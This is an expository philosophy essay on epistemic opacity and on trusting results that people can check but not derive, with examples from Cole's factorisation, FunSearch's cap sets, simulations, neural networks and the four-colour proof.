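# Epistemic Opacity and Trust in Machine-Produced Results That People Can Check but Not Derive

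## Checking a result without being able to derive it

Computers now produce proofs, predictions and scientific findings that people can confirm but nobody could have derived. Philosophers of science and mathematics ask when a person may accept such a result and what kind of knowledge, if any, they then have. Much of the difficulty comes from epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know everything about it that is relevant to whether its result is justified.

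Deriving a result means reaching it by one's own reasoning and understanding each step. Checking a result means establishing that it is correct, or probably correct, without having to find it. In school arithmetic, a pupil who can check a sum can usually also do it. But long before there were computers, people working on harder mathematics could check some results that they could not derive.

### The factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1

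In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of numbers of the form 2ᵖ − 1 that he took to be prime, meaning divisible only by themselves and 1. The list included 2⁶⁷ − 1, and Mersenne was wrong. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that this number of 21 digits is composite, the product of smaller numbers, but his method tests whether a number is prime without producing any factors. For 27 years mathematicians had good reason to think that factors existed and no idea what they were. On 31 October 1903 Frank Nelson Cole of Columbia University presented them to the American Mathematical Society:

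2⁶⁷ − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

*On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (Cole, 1903) describes the search. Cole knew from the form of the number that any factor must leave a remainder of 1 or 1,207 on division by 1,608. Using further tests, each eliminating about half of the remaining candidates, he searched up to sixteen million and found no factor. The smaller factor is about twelve times that size. He then tried to write the number as a difference of two squares, x² − y², because any such difference splits into (x − y) × (x + y). By working out which remainders x could leave on division by various small numbers, he narrowed the candidates for x to the sequence 1,323,536,760a + 1,160,932,384, and more sifting left a = 287. That gives x = 381,015,982,504 and y = 380,822,274,783, whose difference and sum are the two factors. In 1911 Cole told the mathematician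 Eric Temple Bell that the work had taken "three years of Sundays," as the Mathematical Association of America retells it.

Checking the answer takes one long multiplication, which means working out 108 products of single digits and adding them up. A patient twelve-year-old could do it in an afternoon. In the same story, Cole does the multiplication in front of his audience without speaking.

The multiplication proves that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite, but showing that the two factors are themselves prime takes a separate test. The check doesn't depend on how Cole found the factors, so a lucky guess would have passed too. How much harder it is to find factors than to check them depends on equipment. MacTutor's *Frank Nelson Cole*, a biography in an online history of mathematics, notes that a computer can now do this factorisation in a few seconds. For longer numbers, finding the factors is still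 much harder than checking them, because with every published method for ordinary computers the work of finding factors grows far faster than the work of multiplying them.

Cole reports that Lucas's calculations indicated that 2⁶⁷ − 1 and 2⁸⁹ − 1 were both composite. In 1911 the American amateur R. E. Powers proved that 2⁸⁹ − 1 is prime. Lucas had given no factors that readers could multiply to check either claim, so the correct claim and the false one looked alike. Readers had to repeat his calculations or trust him.

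### A set of 512 points

Cole understood his own search, but nobody can give a similar account of how the machine-made results were found. A 2023 result about "cap sets" is a small, clear example.

A cap set is a set of points, no three of which lie on a line, in a geometry where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. In dimension 8, a point is a string of eight such digits, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 points. Addition works digit by digit and keeps only the remainder after division by 3, so 2 + 2 = 1. Three different points lie on a line exactly when they sum to zero, which happens when their digits in each of the eight positions are all the same or all different. (The card game Set uses this rule in dimension 4.) The problem is to find the largest cap set in each dimension.

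Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to dimension 6, where it is 112. In dimension 8, the record had been 496. There are too many possibilities to try them all. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰, which has more than 760 digits.

That group, most of them at Google DeepMind, raised the record to 512 with a system they named FunSearch. Half of it is a language model, a neural network trained on text, in this case largely computer code. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training nudges the weights, over a great many examples, in whatever direction reduces the error, so no person writes the rules that the finished network follows. The model wrote short programs that gave each of the 6,561 points a priority. The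 other half is ordinary code, which went through the points from the highest priority down, added each one unless it would complete a line with two points already chosen, and counted the points it had added. The best programs then went back to the model, two at a time, as examples to improve on. The researchers drew on the order of a million samples from the model. Language models often produce plausible nonsense, but here it wasted only computing time, because the ordinary code discarded whatever failed.

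Suppose somebody receives only the 512 points. For any two different points a and b on the list, exactly one point completes the line through them, and it is −(a + b), with each digit reduced to its remainder on division by 3. If a is 01201201 and b is 11021002, the third point is 21111100. The third point always differs from both a and b, so no pair needs special treatment. There are 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs, and if none of them has its third point on the list, the list is a cap set.

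A person checking one pair every half minute would need about 1,090 hours, or half a working year. A laptop can do it in about a second with a program of a few lines.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe problems of this kind as "easy to evaluate" and "hard to solve". The philosophers Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, attribute the difference to search, because discovering a proof typically requires searching with no bound fixed in advance, while verifying a proof or carrying out a calculation does not. They also point to the kind of statement being proved. "There is a cap set of 512 points in dimension 8" is an existence claim, so one finite object is enough to prove it.

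No list of points could prove that there is no cap set of 513 points in dimension 8, and the pair check has no bearing on that claim. As of November 2026, nobody had proved or disproved it. Holden (2026), in *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$*, still gives 512 as the best known size in dimension 8, not as the largest possible.

### What there is to check, and how

To rule out 513 points, a mathematician would need a proof, a chain of reasoning that leads from accepted starting points to the conclusion. Proofs in journals leave out steps that trained readers can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, written in an exact language in which each step follows a stated rule, so a program can check it. Mathematicians write and check formal proofs with software called proof assistants, most often Lean. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, explains in *Riemann con leche*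 (2026) that Lean is built around a small trusted component, the kernel, which must check every proof before it is accepted.

People first used such software mainly to check proofs that other people had found. In 2021, for example, the number theorist Peter Scholze asked Lean's users to validate his complicated new proof, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts. Machines have since begun to supply proofs as well. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the communities around Lean certified it correct in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), though its new ideas still had to be explained.

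A certificate is something supplied with a result that makes it easier to check. A proof is one kind, and Cole's factors are another. The claim that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite is hard to check on its own, but a reader who has the factors only needs to multiply them. The 512 points don't need a certificate because they can be tested directly.

When a result cannot be tested directly and comes without a certificate, a doubter has to examine the process that produced it. Cole did this for 2⁶¹ − 1 because he thought P. Seelhoff's published proof that the number is prime was "hardly satisfactory", and he established the fact again with his own computation. Doing the same for FunSearch would mean examining its language model. Anyone with access to the model's weights can inspect them, but they are a very long list of numbers, and nobody can tell from them why the model proposed one program rather than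 another.

Outside mathematics, results seldom come with certificates. A computer simulation, such as a model of the atmosphere, works out what a system will do by starting from a description of it and applying rules for how it changes in small time steps. People wrote the rules and can defend them, often by appeal to known physics, but no one could follow the billions of steps in a run. For a trained neural network, people wrote only the training procedure, not the rules the network follows. Neither a simulation nor a neural network gives a result that people can check with a simple calculation such as multiplication.

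People who cannot derive a result can still test it by experiment or judge it by its source's track record. Suppose a neural network identifies a molecule as likely to kill a certain bacterium. A chemist can make the molecule and test it on the bacterium, and the outcome does not depend on how the network chose it. A ship's captain who reads a forecast of tomorrow's storm cannot test it today, so the captain relies on how often earlier forecasts from the same source were correct.

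People check by hand, by program, by experiment and by past record, and these methods give different assurance. A hand check relies on little besides arithmetic and attention, but it is practical only for small problems. Most people would get bored checking even 130,816 pairs, and bored people make mistakes. A program removes the boredom, but the checker must then rely on the program and the machine that runs it. Experiments can be flawed, and they usually test only a finite number of cases of a more general claim. A past record is evidence about the source, not about the particular result. Lucas's record was excellent, but anyone who relied on it for 2⁸⁹ − 1 would have been misled.

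### Four questions

Whether people should trust results of this kind is at least four separate questions, which can have different answers in the same case.

One question is whether it is rational to believe the result, given the person's evidence. Someone who read Lucas in 1900 had good reason to believe that both of his numbers were composite, because Lucas was a leading expert on exactly this subject and the reader had no sign that he was wrong.

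The reader did not know that 2⁸⁹ − 1 is composite, because that claim is false and nobody can know something false. The other belief was true, but it also rested on Lucas's word, and the reader would have held it just as firmly if it had been false. Some philosophers would still call it knowledge, because Lucas was generally a reliable source on primes. Others would say that knowledge requires more from the reader or from Lucas.

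If it is knowledge, a further question is whether it is a priori, meaning justified by reasoning and not by observation or experiment. Mathematicians have traditionally taken their theorems to be known in this way. A person who multiplies Cole's factors on paper seems to be reasoning, although they also rely on eyesight, ink and memory. It is less clear whether a person who runs the pair check on a laptop and reads "no lines found" is reasoning. Some philosophers hold that the laptop has carried out the person's reasoning, only faster. Others hold that the person has observed the laptop's output and concluded, from the laptop's reliability, that the list is a cap set.

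The last question is whether the person understands why the result is true well enough to explain it, adapt it and use it in new cases. The cap set shows how far understanding can lag behind checking. FunSearch had produced a program and not just a list of points. Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the program and noticed that a point's priority depended on whether the same digit appeared at matching distances from the two ends of its string of digits. They used this to work out an explicit construction by hand, which resembled the Hill cap, a classical 112-point cap set in dimension 6. They claimed "a degree of understanding", which seems about right.

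Three years later Holden, with help from an OpenAI coding tool, gave a recipe for enlarging certain cap sets and a proof of about a page that it always works. The recipe starts with a cap set that stays the same when the signs of two chosen coordinates are reversed (which swaps 1 and 2 and leaves 0 alone). If the set has s points, of which c have zeros in both of those coordinates, the recipe produces a cap set of 4(s + c) points with two more dimensions. For the Hill cap, s is 112 and c is 16, so the new set has 4 × 128 = 512 points. It is the FunSearch set, up to a change of coordinates. Applied to a 236-point set known since 1994, where c is 40, the recipe gives 1,104 points in dimension 9, against a previous record of 1,082.

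A reader of that proof can derive the 512 points from the Hill cap and explain why no three of them lie on a line. Someone who ran the pair check in December 2023 also correctly believed that no three lie on a line, on evidence that was hard to fault, but could not have derived the points or explained why this was true.

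## What epistemic opacity is

A ship's captain who reads a storm forecast knows nothing about the computation behind it and, unlike Cole's audience, can't check the result by multiplying. Philosophers usually explain what the captain lacks by starting with two definitions from Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science at the University of Virginia.

### Humphreys's definitions

In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), Humphreys called the path from a simulation's initial state to its final state epistemically opaque because "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection ..." (quoted in Beisbart 2021, *Opacity thought through*). In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he defined opacity more generally. A process is opaque "relative to a cognitive agent X at time t" when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it. It is *essentially*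 opaque to X when "it is impossible, given the nature of X", for X to know them all.

The definitions apply to processes, not to results. Cole's search for the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 can be opaque to somebody, but the factors themselves are neither opaque nor transparent. Opacity is also relative to a person and a time. A program may be opaque to its user but not to its author, and a month of study may make it no longer opaque to the user. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), which applies the definitions to artificial intelligence, concludes that no computing system is opaque in itself. The word "all" in the definitions makes opacity very common, since a process is still opaque to a person who knows 99 of its 100 relevant elements. Humphreys mentions that readers who want a definition of partial opacity could write their own.

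The hardest phrase is "epistemically relevant elements". Roughly, an element is relevant if it bears on whether the result is justified. Humphreys says in a footnote that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process, and he gives two examples. In a mathematical proof, one reader may treat a step as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to state. With scientific instruments, philosophers have long disagreed about whether users must know what happens between input and output to know that the display is accurate. For simulations, Humphreys mostly means the individual computations.

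Beisbart objects that this definition does not settle what counts as an element or what it means to know one. A simulation can be treated as one long computation, thousands of time steps, or billions of additions. Large units are all plainly relevant, but a scientist can know something about each of them. Nobody can know all the individual additions, though it is doubtful that every one matters. Knowing an element could mean knowing that it exists, what it does, or that its result is correct. Durán and Formanek, in *Grounds for trust* (2019), offer a tighter definition, on which a process is opaque to people who cannot survey every step of the justification. Beisbart takes this to mean that they cannot check the correctness of the process by hand.

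Essential opacity adds that the obstacle is X's nature. A processor that carries out a billion operations per second does in one second what would take a person almost 32 years at one operation per second, without sleep. Humphreys concludes that "no human can examine and justify every element" of the computation behind a simulation's output. *Solving the Black Box Problem* interprets "impossible" here as a practical matter of limited time, money and computing power. This interpretation fits the processor example better than it fits the word "nature", because a person's budget is not part of their nature.

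Not all simulations are essentially opaque. Humphreys himself notes that people worked out by hand the first versions of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by a simple rule. Newman (2015), in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, attributes the opacity of even large programs to poor software engineering rather than human nature.

Humphreys treats opacity as part of what he calls the anthropocentric predicament, the problem of how people can understand and evaluate "computationally based scientific methods that transcend our own abilities". He argues that philosophers from Locke to Kuhn assumed that humans carry out science and possess the knowledge it produces. These philosophers worried about whether human minds could grasp the world, but the theories they considered were suited to human abilities. A simulation has to suit the machine as well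 as the people who read its output. Humphreys calls this the hybrid scenario and contrasts it with a fully automated science, in which human limits would no longer affect how machines represent anything. He found the automated scenario more interesting, but he expected the hybrid one to last for the near term and limited his discussion to it.

### Whether simulation raises a new problem

Humphreys wrote the 2009 paper as a reply to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued in *The philosophy of simulation* (2009) that simulations "raise few if any new philosophical problems". *Computer Simulations in Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013, revised 2026) explains their reasoning. A simulation raises the modelling question of whether its equations describe the real system well and the mathematical question of whether the computer's approximate solution is close enough to the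 true one. Philosophers and mathematicians already had ways of dealing with both.

Frigg and Reiss illustrate this with pendulums. An ordinary pendulum has a manageable equation, but the model of a double pendulum, in which a second pendulum hangs from the first, can only be solved numerically. The terms in the equations still mean the same things, so Frigg and Reiss hold that the equations relate to the world in the same way.

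Humphreys replies that Frigg and Reiss confuse what the symbols mean with how scientists apply them. To get a prediction from the double pendulum's equations, somebody has to run a process on a real machine, and that process takes time and has more steps than anyone can follow. Frigg and Reiss also suggest that if mathematicians found functions that solved the difficult equations exactly, the model would relate to the world just as before. Humphreys thinks the relation would change, because the opacity between model and application would disappear. He gives little weight to what people could work out in principle, since a weather model that took a million years to run would be useless for forecasting.

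Eric Winsberg, another philosopher of simulation, argues against separating the two questions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, modellers sometimes choose equations partly because they cancel errors that the computer introduces by working in finite steps. Nobody can then establish that the equations are right separately from establishing that the computer has solved them well.

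Winsberg's point seems to me the stronger of the two against Frigg and Reiss, because it names something that the older framework cannot handle.

Humphreys's case for novelty is less secure. He grants that other instruments already had to process the outputs of radio telescopes and scanning tunnelling microscopes, and that large teams already produced work no single member understood. He says only that the sources of opacity in computing are "very different", and leaves readers to judge what counts as new. For somebody deciding whether to accept a result, novelty matters less than it may appear, since an old problem about instruments can still be unsolved.

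### What later accounts repair

Under Humphreys's definitions, a program with one unexamined line and a climate model both count as opaque. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (2024), proposes that opacity comes in degrees. A process can be more opaque to one person than to another, and it can become less opaque to either of them over time. When the opacity is essential, the person's nature determines the minimum to which it can be reduced.

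San Pedro's example is the ordinary pendulum. If θ is its angle from the vertical, L its length and g the acceleration due to gravity, it obeys

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

This equation has no solution in sines and cosines, so modellers usually have a computer work through the motion in small steps. For small swings, however, sin θ nearly equals θ. At 10 degrees the two differ by about half a percent. Replacing sin θ with θ gives an equation with an exact solution, θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t), where θ₀ is the angle of release. A student with a year of calculus can follow the whole derivation. San Pedro concludes that expert knowledge can reduce the opacity of a simulation and, in this case, remove it entirely.

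The example supports a weaker conclusion. The simple formula gives a period about 15 percent too short for a pendulum released from the horizontal, so the expert's transparent replacement for the opaque process answers only part of the original question. San Pedro considers the related worry that the opacity has merely moved into the expert's know-how. He also leaves open how to measure degrees of opacity.

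Humphreys's definition has another defect. A simulation need not count as opaque to someone who knows every step, even if she does not understand why it came out as it did. Beisbart describes a super-scientist, Susan, who has checked every computation in a simulation. She knows that a variable exceeded 1 at some step and that it had exceeded 0.8 one step earlier. She may still not see that the earlier value is part of the reason for the later one, and she may not be able to say what would have happened if one computation had gone wrong.

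Beisbart therefore defines a use of a method as opaque to the extent that average scientists, who have set the method up and just applied it for the first time, find it hard to know and to understand why the outcome arose. He follows the philosopher Alison Hills in holding that people who understand an outcome can say how it would differ if the set-up were slightly different, and what change in the set-up would have led to a slightly different outcome.

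Counting steps also misses a difficulty specific to large models built by many people. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg (2010) describe it for climate models, and *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel 2020) sets out their account. Over many years, modelling teams add components for the air, the oceans, ice and vegetation, and use "kludges", local fixes with no theoretical motivation, to make them work together. Lenhard and Winsberg call a model transparent when scientists can tell how much each component contributes to its successes and failures. They hold that no method can achieve this for some climate models. Suppose one component makes clouds reflect too much sunlight, and programmers have adjusted the sea ice component until the global temperature comes out right. Even if each component were short enough to read in an afternoon, a good forecast would not show that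 either was correct.

Creel replies that locating the source of a success does not explain it. A political scientist may find that a model of elections succeeds because of one component, the strength of the economy, and still not know why voters respond to it. Her own proposal separates three kinds of knowledge that a skilled user may lack:

- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of the algorithm, the general procedure that turns inputs into outputs. Kludges obscure it, and so do programs that a computer has evolved by random variation and selection.
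- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Two programmers can write the same algorithm in very different ways, and a person may know the algorithm without knowing how either program works.
- **Run transparency** is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the machine and the data. When a balloon carries a telescope high into the atmosphere, cosmic rays can flip bits in its electronics and corrupt the data. Reading the program would not reveal this.

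A person can have any one of these without the others, so the right remedy depends on the task. Creel also corrects Humphreys's suggestion that slowing a computation down until a human could examine each step would make it transparent. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to watch, but a person can read the record afterwards. For a large program, the record may take longer than a lifetime to read, and reading it may not show how the steps combine to produce the result.

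Humphreys, San Pedro and Beisbart all measure opacity against an agent's abilities. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from an agent's limitations and would not change if they did. He calls such cases agent-neutral and agent-independent. One apparent example is a program with 300 independent yes-or-no branches. It has 2³⁰⁰ routes, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and no physical being, however clever, could try them one at a time. A defender of Humphreys can answer that a being without physical limits could try them all, so the opacity is still relative to agents, though it covers every agent that could exist. Boge and Grünke, in *Computer Simulations, Machine Learning and the Laplacean Demon*, distinguish fundamental opacity from contingent kinds that people might overcome, and Beisbart notes that their definition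 of the fundamental kind generalises over agents.

Neural networks require one more distinction, because nobody wrote the rules they follow. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder 2026) reports that Florian Boge (2022) separates opacity about *how* a deep neural network learns from opacity about *what* it learns. An example of the second kind is not knowing whether a network that sorts X-ray images has learned to recognise a disease or the hospital where most of the sick patients were scanned.

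How a network learned can also be opaque, because knowing the rule that adjusts each weight does not explain why millions of adjustments produce a network that works. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that designers with full access to the learning process may still not understand how their network learns. This kind of opacity is less obvious, since students write training procedures as homework, and Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), use Creel's terms to call such procedures transparent.

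### Four cases

A pocket calculator shows that 4,871 × 362 = 1,763,302, but most users know nothing about its circuits. If the steps in those circuits are epistemically relevant, the calculation is opaque to these users by Humphreys's definition. It is not essentially opaque, because a person could learn the procedure and do it on paper. By Beisbart's definition it is hardly opaque. The display shows 1,763,302 because that is the product, and anyone can say that multiplying by 363 would have given 4,871 more.

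Creel's distinctions are useful when a result looks wrong. Some cheap calculators give 0.9999999 for 1 ÷ 3 × 3. A user who knows how to divide and multiply will be puzzled until they learn that the machine carries out the arithmetic with only a fixed number of digits.

The accounts agree that a climate model involves opacity but disagree about where it lies. Beisbart uses the example of HadCM3, a British model that couples the atmosphere to the ocean. A 400-year run in half-hour steps has about seven million time steps, each with many calculations, so by Humphreys's definition the run is essentially opaque to every human being.

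Beisbart looks instead at an outcome, the model's prediction in one study that average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Knowing why the model produced this figure is not too hard, he argues, because scientists know the starting conditions and the model's equations, and have tested whether the program solves them. Understanding why is much harder. Hardly anyone could say, without running the model again, how the figure would change under a different treatment of clouds, or what would have made it 0.32 metres. Reruns can answer such questions, but on one processor a low-resolution version took about four hours to simulate a month, so a century would take 200 days.

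The accounts also imply different remedies. Rewriting the model without kludges would remove much of what troubles Lenhard and Winsberg, but Humphreys's seven million time steps would remain. A faster computer would speed up Beisbart's reruns but would not show which component is responsible for the model's success.

The third case is a neural network whose weights are all public. A small network that classifies 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits might have 30 units in a middle layer and 10 output units, one per digit. It would have 784 × 30 + 30 × 10 = 23,820 connection weights. A person who did one multiplication every half minute could trace its response to a single image in about 200 hours. If the computations are the relevant elements, this process is not essentially opaque, and after those 200 hours it is no longer opaque to that person.

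Publishing the network's weights removes secrecy, but by Creel's and Beisbart's standards the network is still opaque. Someone who has checked every multiplication knows that the unit for 7 received the highest score, but cannot say why these weights let the network recognise sevens or which change to the image would have produced a 1.

Humphreys's later work comes closer to this verdict. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) describes his idea of "representational opacity", in which a network's internal features may not correspond to any concept people have. If the meaning of those features is a relevant element, someone who traced all the arithmetic would still not know everything relevant. The disagreement makes no practical difference for a network with many billions of weights, because nobody could trace its arithmetic anyway.

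The last case is a colleague who looks at a conjecture and says that it is false. If the relevant elements are events in the colleague's brain, the process is essentially opaque to everyone, including the colleague. If they are the colleague's reasons, half an hour of conversation may make it transparent. Under Beisbart's definition, the process falls somewhere in between, because the colleague can explain the judgement and say whether it would survive a small change to the conjecture, but may be unable to say where the hunch came from. Creel's three kinds of transparency barely apply, since she defined them for computer programs.

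### Whether opacity removes justification

A person facing an opaque process lacks one possible ground for believing its result, which is having gone through the process and confirmed that it was sound, but they may have others. Concluding that they have none would require the premise that nobody is justified in believing a result unless they know or understand how the process produced it. This premise does not follow from San Pedro's degrees, Beisbart's difficulty, Creel's three kinds of knowledge, Boge's two dimensions or the climate modellers' trouble with separating components. Alvarado moves the source of opacity away from the person, but this too leaves open what other evidence the person might have. The premise is also hard to believe, because it would mean that people who have never studied the retina are not justified in believing what they see.

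Humphreys's definition of opacity does not settle whether people must know the steps of a simulation to be justified in believing its result, and he describes the parallel question about instruments as a long-standing issue. If an "epistemically relevant element" were by definition something a person must know in order to be justified, opacity would remove justification automatically. But then nobody could show that a simulation is opaque just by pointing to the number of its steps. They would first have to show that users need to know those steps, which is the point in dispute.

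Opacity does make errors harder to find. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project that maps galaxies, computed the same quantity with two standard cosmology packages and discovered previously unknown coding errors. Many cosmologists had been relying on slightly wrong software. But the scientists found the errors by comparing outputs, without first needing to understand every line of both packages.

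Some philosophers argue that people may trust simulations by default, much as they trust experts whose minds they cannot inspect. Alvarado (2020), in *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, thinks this misdescribes how scientists treat one another, since they question speakers at conferences and expect papers to justify their methods. He adds that software gives specific grounds for doubt, citing a review that found one or two faulty lines in every hundred. This is a good reason to ask for evidence that a particular program works, but that evidence need not come from reading its code. Durán and Formanek, for instance, look to the reliability of the method, a view they call computational reliabilism.

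Doboszewski and Elder reach a similar position by considering black hole imaging, where nobody can visit the object to compare it with the picture. They would accept machine learning there only where other methods provide independent checks, and with those checks they see little need to make the networks interpretable. They worry more about simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, because modellers do not fully understand why these simulations succeed or fail. A network trained on them could reproduce their mistakes, and fully explaining the network would not correct those mistakes.

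## Computer proofs too long to read, and whether they give mathematical knowledge

Scientists who trust a simulation because other methods agree with it have empirical knowledge, and few of them mind, since their subject is empirical. Relying on empirical knowledge is a bigger problem for mathematicians, who have traditionally regarded their theorems as a priori knowledge. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four color theorem using computations that nobody could read through, and philosophers still disagree about what kind of knowledge the proof gives.

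### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of England's counties and noticed that four colours were enough to keep neighbouring counties distinct. He asked whether four colours are enough for every map. Two countries count as neighbours only if they share a stretch of border, since otherwise a map shaped like a sliced pie would need as many colours as it has slices. Each country must also be in one piece.

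Appel and Haken (1977), in *The Solution of the Four-Color-Map Problem*, credit the basic strategy to Alfred Kempe, a barrister who published a mistaken proof in 1879. Kempe assumed that some maps need five colours and tried to derive a contradiction from the one with the fewest countries. He needed to consider only maps in which at most three countries meet at any point. If each country with k neighbours is given the number 6 − k, a formula of Euler's implies that these numbers add up to 12. At least one of them must therefore be positive, which means that some country has five neighbours or fewer. Kempe tried to show that the smallest map needing five colours cannot contain such a country.

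Suppose a smallest map that needs five colours contains a country with four neighbours. Without that country the map is smaller, so four colours are enough for the rest. If the neighbours use at most three colours, the fourth is free for the missing country. Otherwise, they are red, blue, green and yellow, in order around it. If no chain of red and green countries connects the red neighbour to the green one, swapping the two colours along every such chain from the red neighbour turns that neighbour green and frees red for the missing country. If a chain does connect them, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow on the blue neighbour's side frees blue. Either way, four colours are enough for the whole map, which contradicts the assumption that it needs five.

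For a country with five neighbours, Kempe made two such swaps at once. In 1890, after the proof had stood for eleven years, Percy Heawood showed that it was faulty because the two swaps can interfere with each other.

Appel and Haken replaced the five-neighbour country with a long list of larger arrangements, called configurations. They had to show that the list is unavoidable, meaning that every map of the relevant kind contains at least one of the listed configurations. They also had to show that each configuration is reducible, meaning that it cannot occur in a smallest five-colour map. Together these two facts rule out a smallest five-colour map, and therefore any five-colour map.

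To prove that a list is unavoidable, mathematicians give each country with k neighbours an electric charge of 6 − k and move charge between countries by fixed rules. The total stays at 12, so some country must end up with positive charge. Suppose that no country has fewer than five neighbours, and that each country with exactly five gives a fifth of a unit to every neighbour that has seven or more neighbours. A five-neighbour country keeps some charge only if it touches a country with five or six neighbours. A seven-neighbour country starts at −1, so it becomes positive only if at least six of its neighbours have five neighbours each, in which case two of those six touch each other. A country with eight neighbours starts at −2 and gains at most 8/5, and countries with more neighbours also stay negative. Every such map therefore contains a five-neighbour country next to one with five or six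 neighbours. Appel and Haken used 487 rules instead of one and worked through about 10,000 cases by hand.

The computer tested reducibility. Robin Wilson's *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (2016) explains the test with a configuration of four countries, each with five neighbours, inside a ring of six. There are 31 essentially different ways to colour the ring. Sixteen extend directly to the four countries inside, and the other fifteen extend after colour swaps like Kempe's. A ring of 14 countries, the largest in the proof, has 199,291 such colourings. Appel and Haken estimated that a person working 40 hours a week would need about five years to check the output for one of the harder configurations by hand.

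Writers usually give the number of configurations as 1,834, as Cook (2026) does in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*. Wilson gives 1,936 for the preprint and 1,482 for the version published in 1977, after Appel and Haken had removed repeats and configurations that contained smaller ones. The whole project used 1,200 hours of computer time. The journal's referees checked the hand-made part from the full notes and the reducibility computations with an independent program.

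### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this proof had changed mathematics. He held that traditional proofs are convincing, formalizable and surveyable. A surveyable proof is one that a person can read through and verify as a whole. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct his argument, which comes down to these steps:

1. A traditional proof must be surveyable.
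2. The proof of the four-colour theorem is not surveyable, because nobody could check the computations in a lifetime.
3. People who believe the theorem therefore rely on the claim that carefully written programs reliably give true results.
4. That claim is empirical, like a claim about the reliability of a telescope.
5. So their knowledge of the theorem is empirical.

Tymoczko thought that people knew the four-color theorem was true, but knew it partly by experiment, and that calling it a theorem changed the meaning of "proof". In 1987 Stuart Shanker, influenced by Wittgenstein, went further. He held that experiments and proofs are different kinds of thing, so Appel and Haken had not proved anything.

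The argument depends on what "surveyable" means, and Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko moves between two senses. Sometimes he means that a person can take in the proof at a glance, and sometimes that a person can check every step. Many ordinary proofs are too long to take in at a glance, so the argument must be about checking steps. Secco and Pereira borrow the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between local surveyability, the ability to check each step, and global surveyability, the ability to see that steps of this kind would be enough to prove the theorem. Appel and Haken's proof is globally surveyable because a reader can understand why a list that is both unavoidable and reducible proves the theorem, and how the program tests a configuration, without following 199,291 colourings.

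The problem comes more from the length of these proofs than from the use of a computer. Paulson (2023) argues in *When is a computer proof a proof?* that a formal proof can meet all three of Tymoczko's criteria if its author writes it to be legible, though he admits that most authors don't.

### Early replies

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a computer uses the same methods of proof as people, Teller wrote, "a proof that it produced would be a proof in our old sense." A student who cannot follow a professor's argument has no reason to think that the professor means something new by "proof". Teller thus rejected the premise that a proof must be surveyable. He accepted that perhaps nobody could follow the proof Tymoczko discussed, and that people may legitimately worry about mistakes in it.

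This seems right about the word "proof", but it doesn't answer most of Tymoczko's argument. Even if the computation is a proof in the old sense, people who cannot read it still need some reason to believe that it is one. If their reason is that programs are reliable, their knowledge may be empirical even though the proof is not.

Swart (1980) was working on the four-colour problem when Appel and Haken solved it. He treated their proof as an extreme case of proof by exhaustion, in which a mathematician lists all the cases and tests each one. The cases may be few enough for a person to test mentally or so many that only a computer can test them, so Swart saw no difference in kind between surveyable and unsurveyable case-checking. He also rejected the conclusion that the result is empirical, because he held that all mathematical truths are a priori however people arrive at them.

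That last claim does not answer Tymoczko, who asked how people know the theorem. Readers who took Lucas's word that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite and listeners who followed Cole's multiplication believed the same truth on different grounds. Swart also proposed a new category between conjectures and theorems, which suggests that he too thought some results were better established than others.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also writing in 1980, accepted that belief in the theorem rests partly on empirical claims about the computer, but denied that this was new. A person who multiplies two long numbers on paper and accepts the answer relies on the empirical beliefs that they made no slip and that the figure now on the page is the one they reached. On this view, Tymoczko was wrong to suppose that surveyable proofs avoid the problem, and much of traditional mathematics is empirical in the same way.

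The history of the proof supports them on one point, that hand-checking is also fallible. Appel's daughter Laurel spent a month checking the 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. The most serious mistake found later took Haken two weeks to repair, and it was in the part that he and Appel had done by hand. In the 1990s, four other mathematicians produced a shorter proof, with 633 configurations and 32 rules. The part of the original done by hand had worried them most, so they used a computer for that work as well.

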